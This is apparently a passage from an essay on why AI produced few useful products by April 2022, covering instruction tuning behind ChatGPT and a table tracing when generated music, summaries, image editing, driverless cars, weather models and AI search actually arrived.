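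The base model had improved too. OpenAI (2022) built ChatGPT on a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training early that year, and METR later measured that generation's time horizon at about four times GPT-3's. No one released the 2020 model with ChatGPT's training and chat interface, so we can't know how popular it would have been. It would probably have impressed people but made more mistakes than ChatGPT and been much worse at programming.

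ChatGPT can be evidence that AI was weak or that it was only narrowly used, depending on whether training on human feedback added a capability. If it did, the ability to follow instructions was missing until January 2022, when OpenAI made InstructGPT its standard model for developers, and only the ten months between then and ChatGPT were a delay in turning it into a public product. If the training only brought out what GPT-3 could already do, the ability had existed since May 2020 and the delay was two and a half years.

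If ordinary users had to spend an hour on the wording to get a correct answer, they did not have a program that answered questions. The laboratories could have added that ability with a fairly small amount of work, but hardly anyone considered it urgent. OpenAI and DeepMind had published the basic method in 2017, for training simulated robots and game players, and applying it to GPT-3 took under 2% more computation.

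### The missing products of April 2022

The person who asked in April 2022 why AI had produced so little value named seven products that seemed possible but did not exist, or not in a good enough form. This person thought people would put up with occasional mistakes in all seven.

| Product | Closest thing in April 2022 | When it arrived | New ability needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playlists of generated music | OpenAI's Jukebox; soundscape apps | Songs from late 2023 | Yes |
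| Summaries on demand | GPT-3 and Elicit, for short texts | November 2022; whole books from May 2023 | For long texts |
| Writing and brainstorming aids | Jasper and Sudowrite | Already on sale | No |
| Photoshop with many AI tools | DALL-E 2's editing feature | May 2023 | Mostly no |
| Widely available driverless cars | Waymo's taxis near Phoenix | Partly, as taxis in some cities by 2026 | Yes |
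| Much faster physics simulators | Experimental weather models | Weather, February 2025 | Partly |
| A new kind of web search | OpenAI's WebGPT | December 2022 to May 2024 | Mostly no |

Writing aids did not belong on the list. Sudowrite and Jasper were already selling help with fiction and marketing copy, and Sacra's *OpenAI API Enabled Rapid AI Apps* credits OpenAI's API with letting companies like Jasper start quickly without training a model. Investors valued Jasper at $1.5 billion in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. When OpenAI sorted a sample of requests to its early InstructGPT models, 11.2% were for brainstorming and 4.2% for summaries. Someone who followed AI closely had missed these uses, which is good evidence that the products were obscure, though it may also mean that they were not very good.

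The amount of text a model could take in at once limited what it could summarise. For the best GPT-3 models of April 2022, this was about 3,000 words, enough for a short article but not for a book or most laws. OpenAI had summarised whole novels in 2021 by summarising sections and then summarising the summaries, but it never turned this into a product. In May 2023 Anthropic's Claude could take in about 75,000 words, the length of a novel, so it could summarise a novel in one request.

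AI music needed much better technology before it could become a public product. Jukebox, which OpenAI published in April 2020, could imitate singers but took about nine hours to produce one minute of rough sound. By 2024, Suno and Udio were making whole songs in about a minute. In November 2025, the streaming service Deezer said it was receiving 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, about a third of all uploads, but they made up only around 0.5% of listening.

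In April 2022, DALL-E 2 could already replace part of a picture according to a written description. Platformer's *How DALL-E could power a creative revolution* called it "a radical leap forward" from the version of January 2021. Adobe added a similar feature to Photoshop 13 months later, in May 2023. It had trained its own model on pictures it had the right to use, because its professional customers worried about copyright. Drawing the same character in different scenes was still beyond the technology in April 2022, when a critic asked for the same dragon asleep on its gold, at work in a supermarket and at a tea party. Image models did not do this reliably until about 2025.

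Driverless cars needed to make fewer errors more than they needed new features. By autumn 2026, people could hail a driverless car in more than a dozen American cities, but Americans could not yet buy a car that drove itself everywhere.

Weather forecasting is the main success for AI simulators. The hobbyist's model that Gwern mentioned already came close to the standard forecasts on a coarse map. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast beat the leading European system on about 90% of 1,380 measures, and produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip. The European forecasting centre put its own AI model into regular service in February 2025. Weather models could be trained on decades of detailed records, which most branches of physics lack, and AI has not yet produced a general replacement for physical simulation.

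Search is the hardest case to judge. In December 2021 OpenAI described WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and wrote answers with references. In 56% of comparisons, raters preferred its answers to those written by the people whose demonstrations it was trained on. A start-up called Perplexity offered a similar service to the public a year later, and Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023. Google waited until May 2024 to put generated answers at the top of ordinary searches in the United States. Within days, one of these answers included advice to put glue on pizza to keep the cheese from sliding off. Google kept the feature but showed it less often for a while.
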